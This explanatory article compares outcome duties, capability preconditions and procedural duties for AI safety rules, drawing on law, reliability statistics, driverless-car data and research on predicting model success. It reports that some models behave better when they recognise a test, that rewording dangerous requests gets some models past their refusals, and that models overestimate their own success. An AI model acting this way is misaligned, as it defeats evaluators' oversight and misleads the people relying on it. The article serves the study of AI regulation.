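# Should AI safety rules require safe outcomes, or predictability, interpretability and controllability?

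## What is the difference between requiring an outcome and requiring a capability?

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies write rules to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Some are binding laws and others are promises that companies make about their own products, and they cover systems as different as chatbots, car brakes and weapons. A rule can forbid the harm itself, require properties that ought to prevent it, such as predictability or a working off switch, or prescribe the steps that a careful developer would take. This choice affects, among other things, whether anyone can break the rule before somebody gets hurt.

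Take an armed drone that picks and attacks its own targets once a crew has launched it. The hazard is that it strikes the wrong people. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, roughly those that do not or cannot distinguish military targets from civilians. A drafter might respond to the hazard with any of these rules:

- The system must not cause indiscriminate harm.
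- Its effects must be foreseeable and it must be stoppable.
- The developer must assess the risk.

The ban on indiscriminate harm is an *outcome duty*, which forbids or requires a result and lets the party that has to comply choose the means. The demand for foreseeable effects and a way to stop the machine is a *capability precondition*, which bars anyone from developing, releasing or using a system unless the system or the people running it have a stated property. "Capability" here means something that makes a system safer. The instruction to assess the risk is a *procedural duty*, which prescribes steps such as assessment, testing or reporting without requiring a particular result or property.

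The same facts can satisfy one of these rules and break another. Suppose the drone flies for a year and hits only tanks, but its crew never had a working abort signal. Nobody has broken the outcome rule, which bans indiscriminate harm, but the crew has been breaking the stoppability rule since the first flight. Now suppose a drone passes every abort test, its effects are as foreseeable as required, and its developer has filed a thorough risk assessment. If that drone then destroys a crowded bus in an indiscriminate attack, only the outcome rule has been broken.

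### Result, means and conduct in law

Lawyers have argued over a version of this distinction for about a century. The French jurist René Demogue proposed it for contracts. As *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens* summarises his scheme, a party under an obligation of result guarantees the result, while a party under an obligation of means owes only due care. Scholars then used the idea to reconcile two articles of the Napoleonic Code that seemed to conflict, since one excused a party who had been diligent and the other excused only a party who could point to an outside cause. *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat* (Colson, 2024) traces this history up to Belgium's new law of obligations, which has been in force since January 2023 and defines both terms.

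Under the Belgian definitions, the practical difference is what each side must prove. A party with an obligation of means must take all the care of a prudent and reasonable person, and the other side has to prove that it didn't. If the party has an obligation of result, the other side only has to prove that the result was not achieved. The law then presumes fault, and the party can avoid liability only by proving *force majeure*, an outside event beyond its control.

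Courts consider, among other things, how much chance affects the result. A doctor owes careful treatment rather than a cure, because no doctor can guarantee a cure, but operating on the correct knee is an obligation of result. Similarly, a lawyer must meet the filing deadline but doesn't have to win the case. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, courts should likewise consider "the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the expected result" (as reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*) and the other party's ability to influence performance. By analogy, an AI developer would have a fair case for owing only care where users can steer a system into causing harm, but a much weaker case where the fault lies wholly inside the product.

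Colson lists several grades between the two poles. Under an attenuated obligation of result, for example, the injured party has to prove only that the result was not achieved, and the other party can avoid liability by proving it was not at fault. The strictest obligation is one of guarantee, which not even *force majeure* excuses.

Capability preconditions legally work like obligations of result, even though the capability is a means to a safe outcome. The required result is the machine's behavior rather than what happens on the battlefield. For example, a rule might require a drone to respond to an abort signal within two seconds. Stopping the drone is a way of sparing civilians, but a developer whose drone doesn't stop in time has broken the rule, however hard they tried to comply.

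International lawyers distinguish obligations of *conduct* from obligations of *result*. In the 1970s, Roberto Ago proposed separate articles on breaching each kind. He was then special rapporteur of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law. In its later commentary on state responsibility, the commission wrote that the distinction may help establish when a breach has occurred but is not the only consideration.

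A duty to "prevent" harm can be a duty of conduct rather than result, so a clause cannot be classified by its verb. In a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice held that a state's obligation to prevent is "one of conduct and not one of result". A state must use all means reasonably available to it, and does not breach the duty merely because the harm happens anyway. The court applied the same reasoning to environmental harm in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The required conduct includes taking appropriate measures, assessing risks, and notifying and consulting other states, and it varies with what each state is able to do. A court might well therefore treat a treaty clause obliging states to prevent AI disasters as closer to a procedural duty than to an outcome duty. The 2025 opinion added that the line between duties of conduct and duties of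 result is not "necessarily an impermeable one", that the two often coexist, and that neither is automatically more demanding.

### The National Academies grid

Regulators of dangerous industries have their own vocabulary, and it is a mess. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, tries to tidy it up with two distinctions. One is between commanding *means* (an action, a technology, a practice) and commanding *ends* (something to achieve or avoid). The other is between *micro* rules, which target one contributor to a problem, and *macro* rules, which target the whole problem. Crossing the two gives four designs:

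| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular type of valve | Demonstrate the capability to evacuate a building in a designated time |
| Macro | Establish and execute a safety management program | Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards |

Outcome duties are mostly macro-ends rules. A duty to assess the risk of a system as a whole is a macro-means rule, while narrower procedural duties, such as inspecting a component at fixed intervals, are micro-means rules. Capability preconditions are mostly micro-ends rules, and the evacuation rule is a good model for them. It does not dictate the number of staircases, and the owner's compliance can be checked before a fire happens.

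"Performance-based regulation" usually refers to micro-ends rules, but some professionals use it for macro-means rules, a mislabelling that The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) noted. The two kinds of rule are nearly opposite. A macro-means rule requires a firm to run a management system but not to reach any particular level of safety, whereas a micro-ends rule requires the firm to reach a particular level and lets it manage itself as it likes.

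AI policy discussions use the term "guardrails" loosely. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), place most of what people mean by it in the two micro cells. A requirement that an AI-assisted braking system pass the same test as any other brakes is a micro-ends rule. A ban on using race as a variable in a model is a micro-means rule. Their example shows that such a rule can fail to achieve its purpose, because a developer can obey it to the letter while the model learns to discriminate from postal codes.

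### Four properties

Four properties recur in capability preconditions proposed for AI.

- *Predictability* is how well people can forecast a system's behaviour or effects in the conditions of use. A crew that can say before launch what its drone will attack, in a valley that holds both tanks and tractors, has a predictable drone.
- *Interpretability* is how well people can work out from a system's internals why it behaves as it does. An engineer depends on it when tracing a mistaken strike to a part of the neural network that reacts to tarpaulins.
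- *Explainability* is how well someone can give the reasons for a particular output to the people who need them. A bank might manage to tell a rejected applicant which entries in the credit file sank the application, even if nobody there can make sense of the model's internals.
- *Controllability* is how reliably people can direct, limit, correct or stop a system while it runs. An abort signal that still gets through when the enemy jams the radio is an example.

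Official documents do not always use these terms. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares seven sets of principles from governments, NATO and multilateral meetings. Several use "governability" for something close to controllability, namely the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. "Explainability" can cover anything from an operator's grasp of a system's limits to an auditor's access to its design records. None of the seven lists predictability as a principle. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed it as a way to separate acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, and a draft protocol put to the UN talks in 2023 includes it. Liivoja therefore advises against writing a bare list of "-ilities" into a treaty.

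Liivoja also warns that such principles can fail to distinguish between a legal obligation, the means necessary to meet it, and what is merely prudent. IHL does not require that soldiers understand wound ballistics or that weapons be reliable. It does require constant care to spare civilians, and it is hard to see how a commander could take that care without understanding a weapon's limits. Some understanding of the system is then legally necessary, even though IHL does not state this explicitly. A capability precondition would make that understanding a separate duty, so lacking it would itself be a breach.

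### Dangerous capabilities are a different matter

In much AI policy, "capability" means an ability that makes a system more dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A *dangerous-capability threshold* is the level of such an ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers hope tests will show that their system falls below this threshold, but to meet a capability precondition they need tests to show enough of the required capability.

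Thresholds can also determine which systems come under stricter duties. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability), describes this use. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses a figure of 10^25 computing operations in training to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is only a proxy for risk, so the figure serves as a first filter. Developers of models above it must assess them, and the findings determine whether further requirements apply. Those requirements could be of any kind. A regulator could also make a threshold itself a duty by ordering developers to keep risk below a stated level. That would be an outcome duty, with the level of risk as the outcome.

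### Where the line blurs

The outcome a rule forbids can be a state of danger, which exists before anyone is harmed. US workplace law obliges employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are "causing or likely to cause" death or serious physical harm. The National Academies classify this as a macro-ends rule, yet an employer can break it even if nobody gets hurt. A rule that an AI system must not pose an "unreasonable risk" works the same way. The proportionality rule in international humanitarian law has a similar structure, since it prohibits attacks that a commander may expect to cause excessive civilian damage, regardless of the damage they actually cause. By contrast, offshore operators' liability for oil spills under US law arises only after oil has entered the water.

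A rule can also require a capability while describing it by its result. Under IHL, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. This depends on whether the weapon and its crew are able to limit the effects, which is settled before anyone fires. Liivoja suggests that a system that behaves unexpectedly and that nobody can deactivate could fail this test. If so, part of the ban on indiscriminate weapons already, in practice, requires controllability.

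The distinction is hard to draw partly because an end can itself be a means to a further end. Stopping within two seconds is an end for the engineer who designs the abort system and a means for the commander who wants to spare a village. A single US regulation can also contain many commands of different kinds, and one sentence can combine two, as when an employer must provide protective equipment (means) that has passed a fire-resistance test (ends). Each clause therefore has to be classified separately.

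### Three tests for a clause

Three tests do most of the work: what counts as a breach, when a breach can occur, and who must prove what.

| | Outcome duty | Capability precondition | Procedural duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a breach | The forbidden harm or level of risk exists, or the required result does not | The system or its operator lacks the stated property | Someone skipped a step or did it badly |
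| When it can occur | Usually once harm happens; earlier if the clause forbids a risk | On development, release or use without the property | When the step falls due |
| Who must prove what | Usually the regulator or victim proves the result; the developer may plead an excuse, if the law allows one | Where approval comes first, the developer proves the property; otherwise the regulator proves that it is missing | The developer produces records; the regulator proves the gap |

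The entries on proof are the least certain, because a legislature can choose who bears the burden. On the other two tests, "effects can be limited" is a capability precondition. The breach is the lack of an ability, and it can occur at the first use, before the weapon has harmed anyone. "No unreasonable risk" is still an outcome duty, though a developer can break it early.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer can make an outcome requirement work much like a capability requirement, even if the standard's wording stays the same. If a regulator has to show that a released model poses an unreasonable risk, the developer may say nothing until challenged. But a developer that has to show before release that the risk is reasonable needs evidence about the future. The obvious evidence is that people can predict what the model will do, understand why, and stop it. The developer therefore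 has to prepare much as it would if the clause made those capabilities a condition of release.

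## Can a regulator check in advance that a harm will not happen?

A regulator can check in advance for fairly common failures by having someone run the system many times in realistic conditions and count the failures. Rarer failures take more runs to detect, and testing soon becomes impractical. General-purpose AI is also hard to test because nobody knows quite what realistic conditions are.

### The zero-failure calculation

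Suppose a regulator will approve an armed drone only if it attacks the wrong target on fewer than one flight in 1,000. The developer flies it repeatedly on a test range without a mistake. How many of these flights are enough to show that the drone meets the limit?

Call the chance of a failure on any one flight *p*. The chance of a clean flight is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The regulator wants a test that a drone with a failure rate of *p* would pass only one time in 20, so it sets (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solves for *n*:

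*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The top of the fraction is about −3. For small *p* the bottom is very close to −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Showing that failures stay within one in 1,000 flights takes 2,995 flights without a failure, and showing that they stay within one in a million takes just under 3 million.

The resulting "95% confidence" means that a drone whose error rate is exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time. It does not mean that this drone has a 95% chance of being safe. The developer needs the fewest flights when the drone makes no mistakes. If it makes one, the developer needs about 4,700 flights to support the same claim.

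Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answered 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

The formula assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to fail, but neither is true of a general-purpose model. Test prompts tend to resemble each other, and 3,000 rewordings of 100 requests carry much less information than 3,000 unrelated requests. Failures in use are linked too. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a model's refusals can post it online, and thousands of people can use it the same day. The failure rate then depends on how many people want the forbidden answer, which the test did not measure.

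Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Clean flights over a desert are weak evidence about a town. With a general-purpose model, the developer can't draw a representative sample of requests because it doesn't know what people will ask next year, or what they will connect the model to. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, asks how anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist at the time of certification. (Stoica is a Berkeley computer scientist who also co-founded several technology companies.)

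Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If reviewers catch only half of them, the test needs twice as many trials.

Developers can run many trials more easily on language models than on drones, because they can run many copies of a model at once and three million prompts cost far less than three million flights. For language models, choosing the right trials is probably a bigger problem than running enough of them.

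### Cars and aircraft software

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The researchers calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three claims about each rate. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour.

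| Distance needed for 95% confidence that the rate is... | no worse than for human drivers (if no failure occurs) | known to within 20% | 20% better than for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
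| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The last column also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect. Showing that self-driving cars cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety before release by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot projects, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

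Engineers had run into the same problem with aircraft software decades earlier. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should put its chance of running for another *t* hours without failing at *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

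Butler and Finelli reached similar numbers at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing would still take too long if bugs were fixed along the way. When they extrapolated from data on six programs, the last bug that testers had to find would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Testing takes less time for a system that rarely receives new inputs but that testers can run quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the same standard takes about 1.3 years.

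*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that developers don't start from ignorance, since no company would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before the first mile. But its writer, who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues, found that strong claims about safety remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

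Littlewood and Strigini had looked at where that earlier confidence might come from. A good track record helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, an observer with no other information should give the eleventh a one-in-twelve chance of failing. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically. In one of their examples, a regulator who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000, would essentially have to believe it had those odds before testing began.

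IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. But, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless taxis now provide the kind of evidence that Kalra and Paddock found missing. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven 270 million miles autonomously and estimated that they had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes.

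Waymo's more detailed figures run to March 2026 and cover 220.6 million miles with no human driver. Its cars had 0.01 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone per million miles, against 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. For crashes that caused any injury, the rates were 0.71 for Waymo and 3.91 for human drivers.

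These are the company's own figures, but independent researchers have found a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer of the crashes that people typically report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

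The evidence on injuries is strong. It came sooner than the table suggests because the improvement is around 80% rather than 20%, and larger differences take fewer miles to detect. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, and 270 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million minimum even if nobody had died. With one death, the minimum rises to about 435 million. These minimums are based on the national death rate, which also covers motorways and motorcycles and is therefore a poor match for city taxis.

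The results hold only for conditions like those the cars drove in. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo says its cities get no significant snow.

Researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate because crashes are visible, US rules require companies to report them, and Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage. Other companies report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Even with the mileage, the IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and then judge which crashes were serious enough to compare with those involving human drivers. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. To get comparable figures for chatbots, a regulator would need to define a harmful event, require companies to report such events, and obtain a count of uses.

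Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and most of this evidence came from carrying passengers after that. Regulators could have stopped a bad fleet while it was small, but they could not have had these figures before they allowed the cars on the road.

### Do test scores carry over to real use?

For general-purpose AI, the usual substitute for counting harm is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmark scores do not indicate how a model will behave after release, and that regulators who rely on them will certify unsafe systems.

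They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60, because engineers know which factors determine the damage and how. Nobody has a comparable theory for large neural networks. A model that refuses an alarming request might comply with a milder one, or with the same one in capital letters. Littlewood and Strigini had already made much the same point about ordinary software, which fails when particular, non-obvious combinations of events occur rather than when some measurable stress gets too high.

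A model's safety score can depend on how the test requests are worded. Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a safety benchmark built around regulations and company policies, and wrote each one in 20 ways, changing the formatting and the phrasing of the instructions but not the content. They gave every version to 11 language models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% across the versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20%. Some models refused a request for suicide methods or smuggling advice in one wording and answered it in another.

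This experiment is good evidence against trusting a score from a single wording. It also shows why it matters whether trials are independent. Each model gave 3,200 answers, and if all of them had been safe and independent, the 3/*p* rule would have put the failure rate below about 0.1%. But the answers came from only 160 underlying requests, and if rewording a request adds little new information, the limit is closer to 2%.

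The experiment does not establish the broader claim that scores do not indicate real-world behaviour, because Stanovsky and colleagues did not compare any model's score with the harm it did after release. They also tested fairly small models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the largest models may be more or less sensitive to wording. Testers can address part of the problem by using many wordings and reporting the worst result, as these researchers did. Test results can predict real-world behaviour when the test inputs resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial experience in which later use confirmed predictions from testing. But a benchmark can't show that failures will stay below a given limit on requests unlike any it contains.

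Those predictions also assumed that a program behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which is no longer a safe assumption for advanced language models. Researchers have found in recent years that these models can often tell a test from ordinary use, sometimes write in their reasoning that they are being tested, and in some cases behave better when they recognise a test. Running more trials does not help, because a model that recognises one artificial test will probably recognise similar ones. Testers can make tests more realistic, or watch what the model does after release.

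Stoica would keep pre-release testing as a baseline, but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in the real world and on rules about the harm they actually do. He compares this with the law, which punishes people for committing crimes rather than for being able to commit them. The comparison works well for harms that people can see and trace and that society can survive, such as car crashes, but many of the harms that worry AI regulators do not fit that description.

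### What remains difficult after a harm

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that the US Food and Drug Administration can judge drugs by trials because it knows which molecule it is judging, which firm is responsible, and most of what could go wrong, such as liver damage. Trials are designed to make these events frequent enough for statistical analysis. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the most advanced AI fits this model badly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks may spread from one place to another, and many parties help build and run a system.

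It is hard to attribute a harm to a model when so many parties are involved. Suppose a caller with a cloned voice cheats a pensioner out of their savings, then deletes the files. One company may have trained the voice model, another modified it and a third rented out the computers. Even if the police identify the model, the fraudster might have succeeded just as well with a rival's product or without one. A taxi crash is easier to attribute because the car is still at the scene, marked with the company's name. Who should pay is a separate question for liability law.

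Some damage is so diffuse that no victim can tell from their own case that anything is wrong. Suppose a hiring system invites 50% of qualified men to interview but only 48% of equally qualified women. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level, an auditor would need records on about 9,800 men and 9,800 women. One employer may never have that many applicants, even if the system harms thousands of people across all the firms that use it.

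Delay causes a similar problem. If pupils who rely on a chatbot learn less, the effect might not appear until they take exams several years later. By then the company will have replaced the model several times, and the pupils will have used other products too.

The hardest case is a harm so large that regulators cannot let it happen even once to learn from it. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But after a crash, investigators can study the wreckage and the industry can fix the other 999 aircraft. If an AI system helped somebody start a pandemic, the catastrophe would already have happened before anyone could learn from the failure.

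Under the formula for software, a record of ten years without a catastrophe would by itself give only a 50% chance of another ten. Even that assumes the system stays the same, and AI systems change. An outcome duty that covers such harms therefore has to forbid a level of risk as well as the harm itself, and the developer has to estimate that risk with no past failures to count.

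## Can predictability be measured well enough to require it?

Only some kinds of predictability can be measured well enough to require. A regulator can already measure how well someone forecasts whether a language model will succeed at a task, if the task resembles ones on which the model has a record. Forecasts get worse on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers have no comparably developed test for predictions of how a model will act in a new situation or how its use will affect the world. A rule that requires a "predictable" system doesn't specify which of these must be predictable.

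### Four things a rule might want predicted

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set out a research programme on AI predictability in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They want people to be able to anticipate whether an output will be good, for example correct or safe. They don't ask that people foresee every output, since a system whose answers everyone already knew would be of little use. Someone who asks for a marketing speech, for instance, may hope for surprising wording but still want to know whether the speech will contain a slur.

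Take an AI agent that handles customer service for an airline. A rule could be about any of these:

| Object of prediction | Example | Could a regulator test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| A future model's abilities | Will next year's model handle group bookings? | Roughly, by scoring old forecasts |
| Success on a given task | Will the agent process this refund correctly? | Yes, for tasks like those in the test |
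| Behaviour in a new situation | What will it do if a passenger claims to be the airline's chief executive? | Only for situations that testers think of |
| Effects in the world | Will passengers miss flights because they trusted it? | Hardly, without a pilot |

Developers forecast future abilities with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of these laws extrapolate reliably to particular tasks. One reason is that developers keep training a model after the main run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this further training can shift performance substantially even when the computing power spent on the main run stays the same.

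Predicting an existing model's missing benchmark scores is easier than predicting what future models will be able to do. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of 7.6% for the median of 84 models. But when *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted the abilities of models one semester ahead, the error varied a lot from one period to the next and was larger for reasoning models. A regulator could reasonably make developers file such forecasts and publish how they turned out, but making release depend on them would be premature.

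Research on behaviour is newer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures a model's tendencies, such as taking risks or answering questions beyond its knowledge, as well as its abilities. It uses both to predict whether the model's answers will be correct. This still falls short of predicting what an agent will do without instructions.

Effects are the hardest to predict because they also depend on what other people do. For weapons, effects matter most, and states disagree about what "predictable" should mean.

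### How to score a forecast

Suppose the airline's agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at seven. Forecaster A had given every task a 70% chance of success. Forecaster B had given 90% to each of the seven that succeeded and 10% to each of the three that failed.

Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help decide which tasks to give the agent. B's forecasts are off by ten percentage points in both groups, but they perfectly separate the successes from the failures.

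A second measure, *discrimination*, captures this difference. Its score, the AUROC, is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores 1.

The *Brier score* combines both qualities. Write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, subtract the forecast, square the difference, and average over all the tasks. Lower is better:

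- A: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21
- B: (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.01

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating its real beliefs, so a developer gains nothing by misreporting its forecasts. However, a fixed limit on the score, where lower is better, would make a poor rule. Someone who knows only an agent's average success rate scores 0.21 if the agent succeeds 70% of the time, but about 0.01 if it succeeds 99% of the time or fails 99% of the time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

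The programme proposes a "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which performance stays above a set minimum and forecasting error stays below a set maximum. A self-driving car that can't drive safely in fog may still be safe to use if people can tell beforehand which trips will be foggy. This is a good template for a legal requirement because it requires the system to work and someone to know the conditions in which it does.

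### Assessors

An *assessor* is a model trained on another model's successes and failures to estimate that model's chance of success on a new task. Older assessors typically did badly on unfamiliar material. To improve on them, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, described each question by what answering it requires.

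The researchers collected 16,108 questions covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated every question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and also rated how hard the answer was to guess. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a question's 19 ratings, without its text, how likely the model was to answer correctly.

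They tested it on unseen questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. For comparison, they also trained a language model to predict success directly from the text. The preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), gives the full figures:

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
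|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, ratings-based assessor | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Discrimination, text-based assessor | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, ratings-based assessor | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The calibration is impressive, with stated probabilities off by only about four percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks. The discrimination is more modest, since 0.75 means that the assessor ranks one success-failure pair in four in the wrong order. That is good enough to decide which of several models should answer a query, but a weak basis for letting an agent act unsupervised where a mistake could kill someone.

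Prediction also got worse for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, with discrimination falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such declines mainly to a shortage of questions in their set that are hard enough for the best models to fail. If they are right, adding harder questions would improve prediction, but they have not yet shown that it does.

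All of these were text questions rather than long tasks in which an agent uses tools. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found that failure predictors had mostly learned to recognise difficult problems and weak models. When different models attempted the same problem, the predictors' discrimination was only 0.60 to 0.61, compared with 0.72 from knowing only which model had made the attempt. A predictor can therefore score well overall but still be poor at detecting whether a particular run is going wrong.

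### Asking the model, or its users

Asking the model how likely it is to succeed would take less work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for this estimate before each of 1,140 coding tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family.

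In a second experiment, models chose whether to accept each of a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so the choices were often bad.

Later studies still find that models are overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before attempting command-line tasks, and their estimates were 13 to 41 percentage points too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that even after finishing its tasks, a Gemini agent estimated its success rate at 77%, when it was 22%.

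*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

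Users also predict what a system will do, and they tend to assume that a system that can do hard things can do easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They used five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, and asked people how hard the questions looked.

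People's sense of difficulty predicted errors to some extent. But with few exceptions, the models still made mistakes on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on the harder ones. Larger models trained to follow instructions also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible but wrong answers. In a second study, participants often marked wrong answers as right. People and models together made few enough errors for safe use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

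Those models date from 2020 to 2023 and did not use tools or extended reasoning. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes can still surprise people. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 beat 142 people at everyday reasoning about cause and effect, but some weaker models matched the human pattern of answers more closely. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. As of July 2026, then, success at difficult coding did not guarantee success at tasks people find trivial. The puzzles target a particular weakness, so the scores don't show how often models surprise people in ordinary use.

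### A specimen clause

A regulator that wanted to require predictability today would do best to require it for success on given tasks, and to rely on an assessor rather than on the model's confidence or the users' intuition. For the airline's agent, the clause might read:

> The provider may release the agent only if it passes a test that an accredited laboratory runs and reports to the regulator. The provider pays for the test and supplies the exact version that it will release. An assessor, fixed before the test, states the probability that the agent will complete each task without breaking a listed rule. The laboratory draws 2,000 tasks at random from the records of a supervised pilot, and 1,000 more of kinds that the assessor has not met. It checks the answer key and keeps the tasks secret. After the assessor's forecast, the agent attempts each task five times, with the request worded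 differently each time. To pass, calibration error must be at most 0.05 and discrimination at least 0.75 in each set of tasks. Where the assessor gives a probability of 95% or more, at least 95% of attempts must succeed. In use, the agent must hand any task with a probability below 95% to a person.

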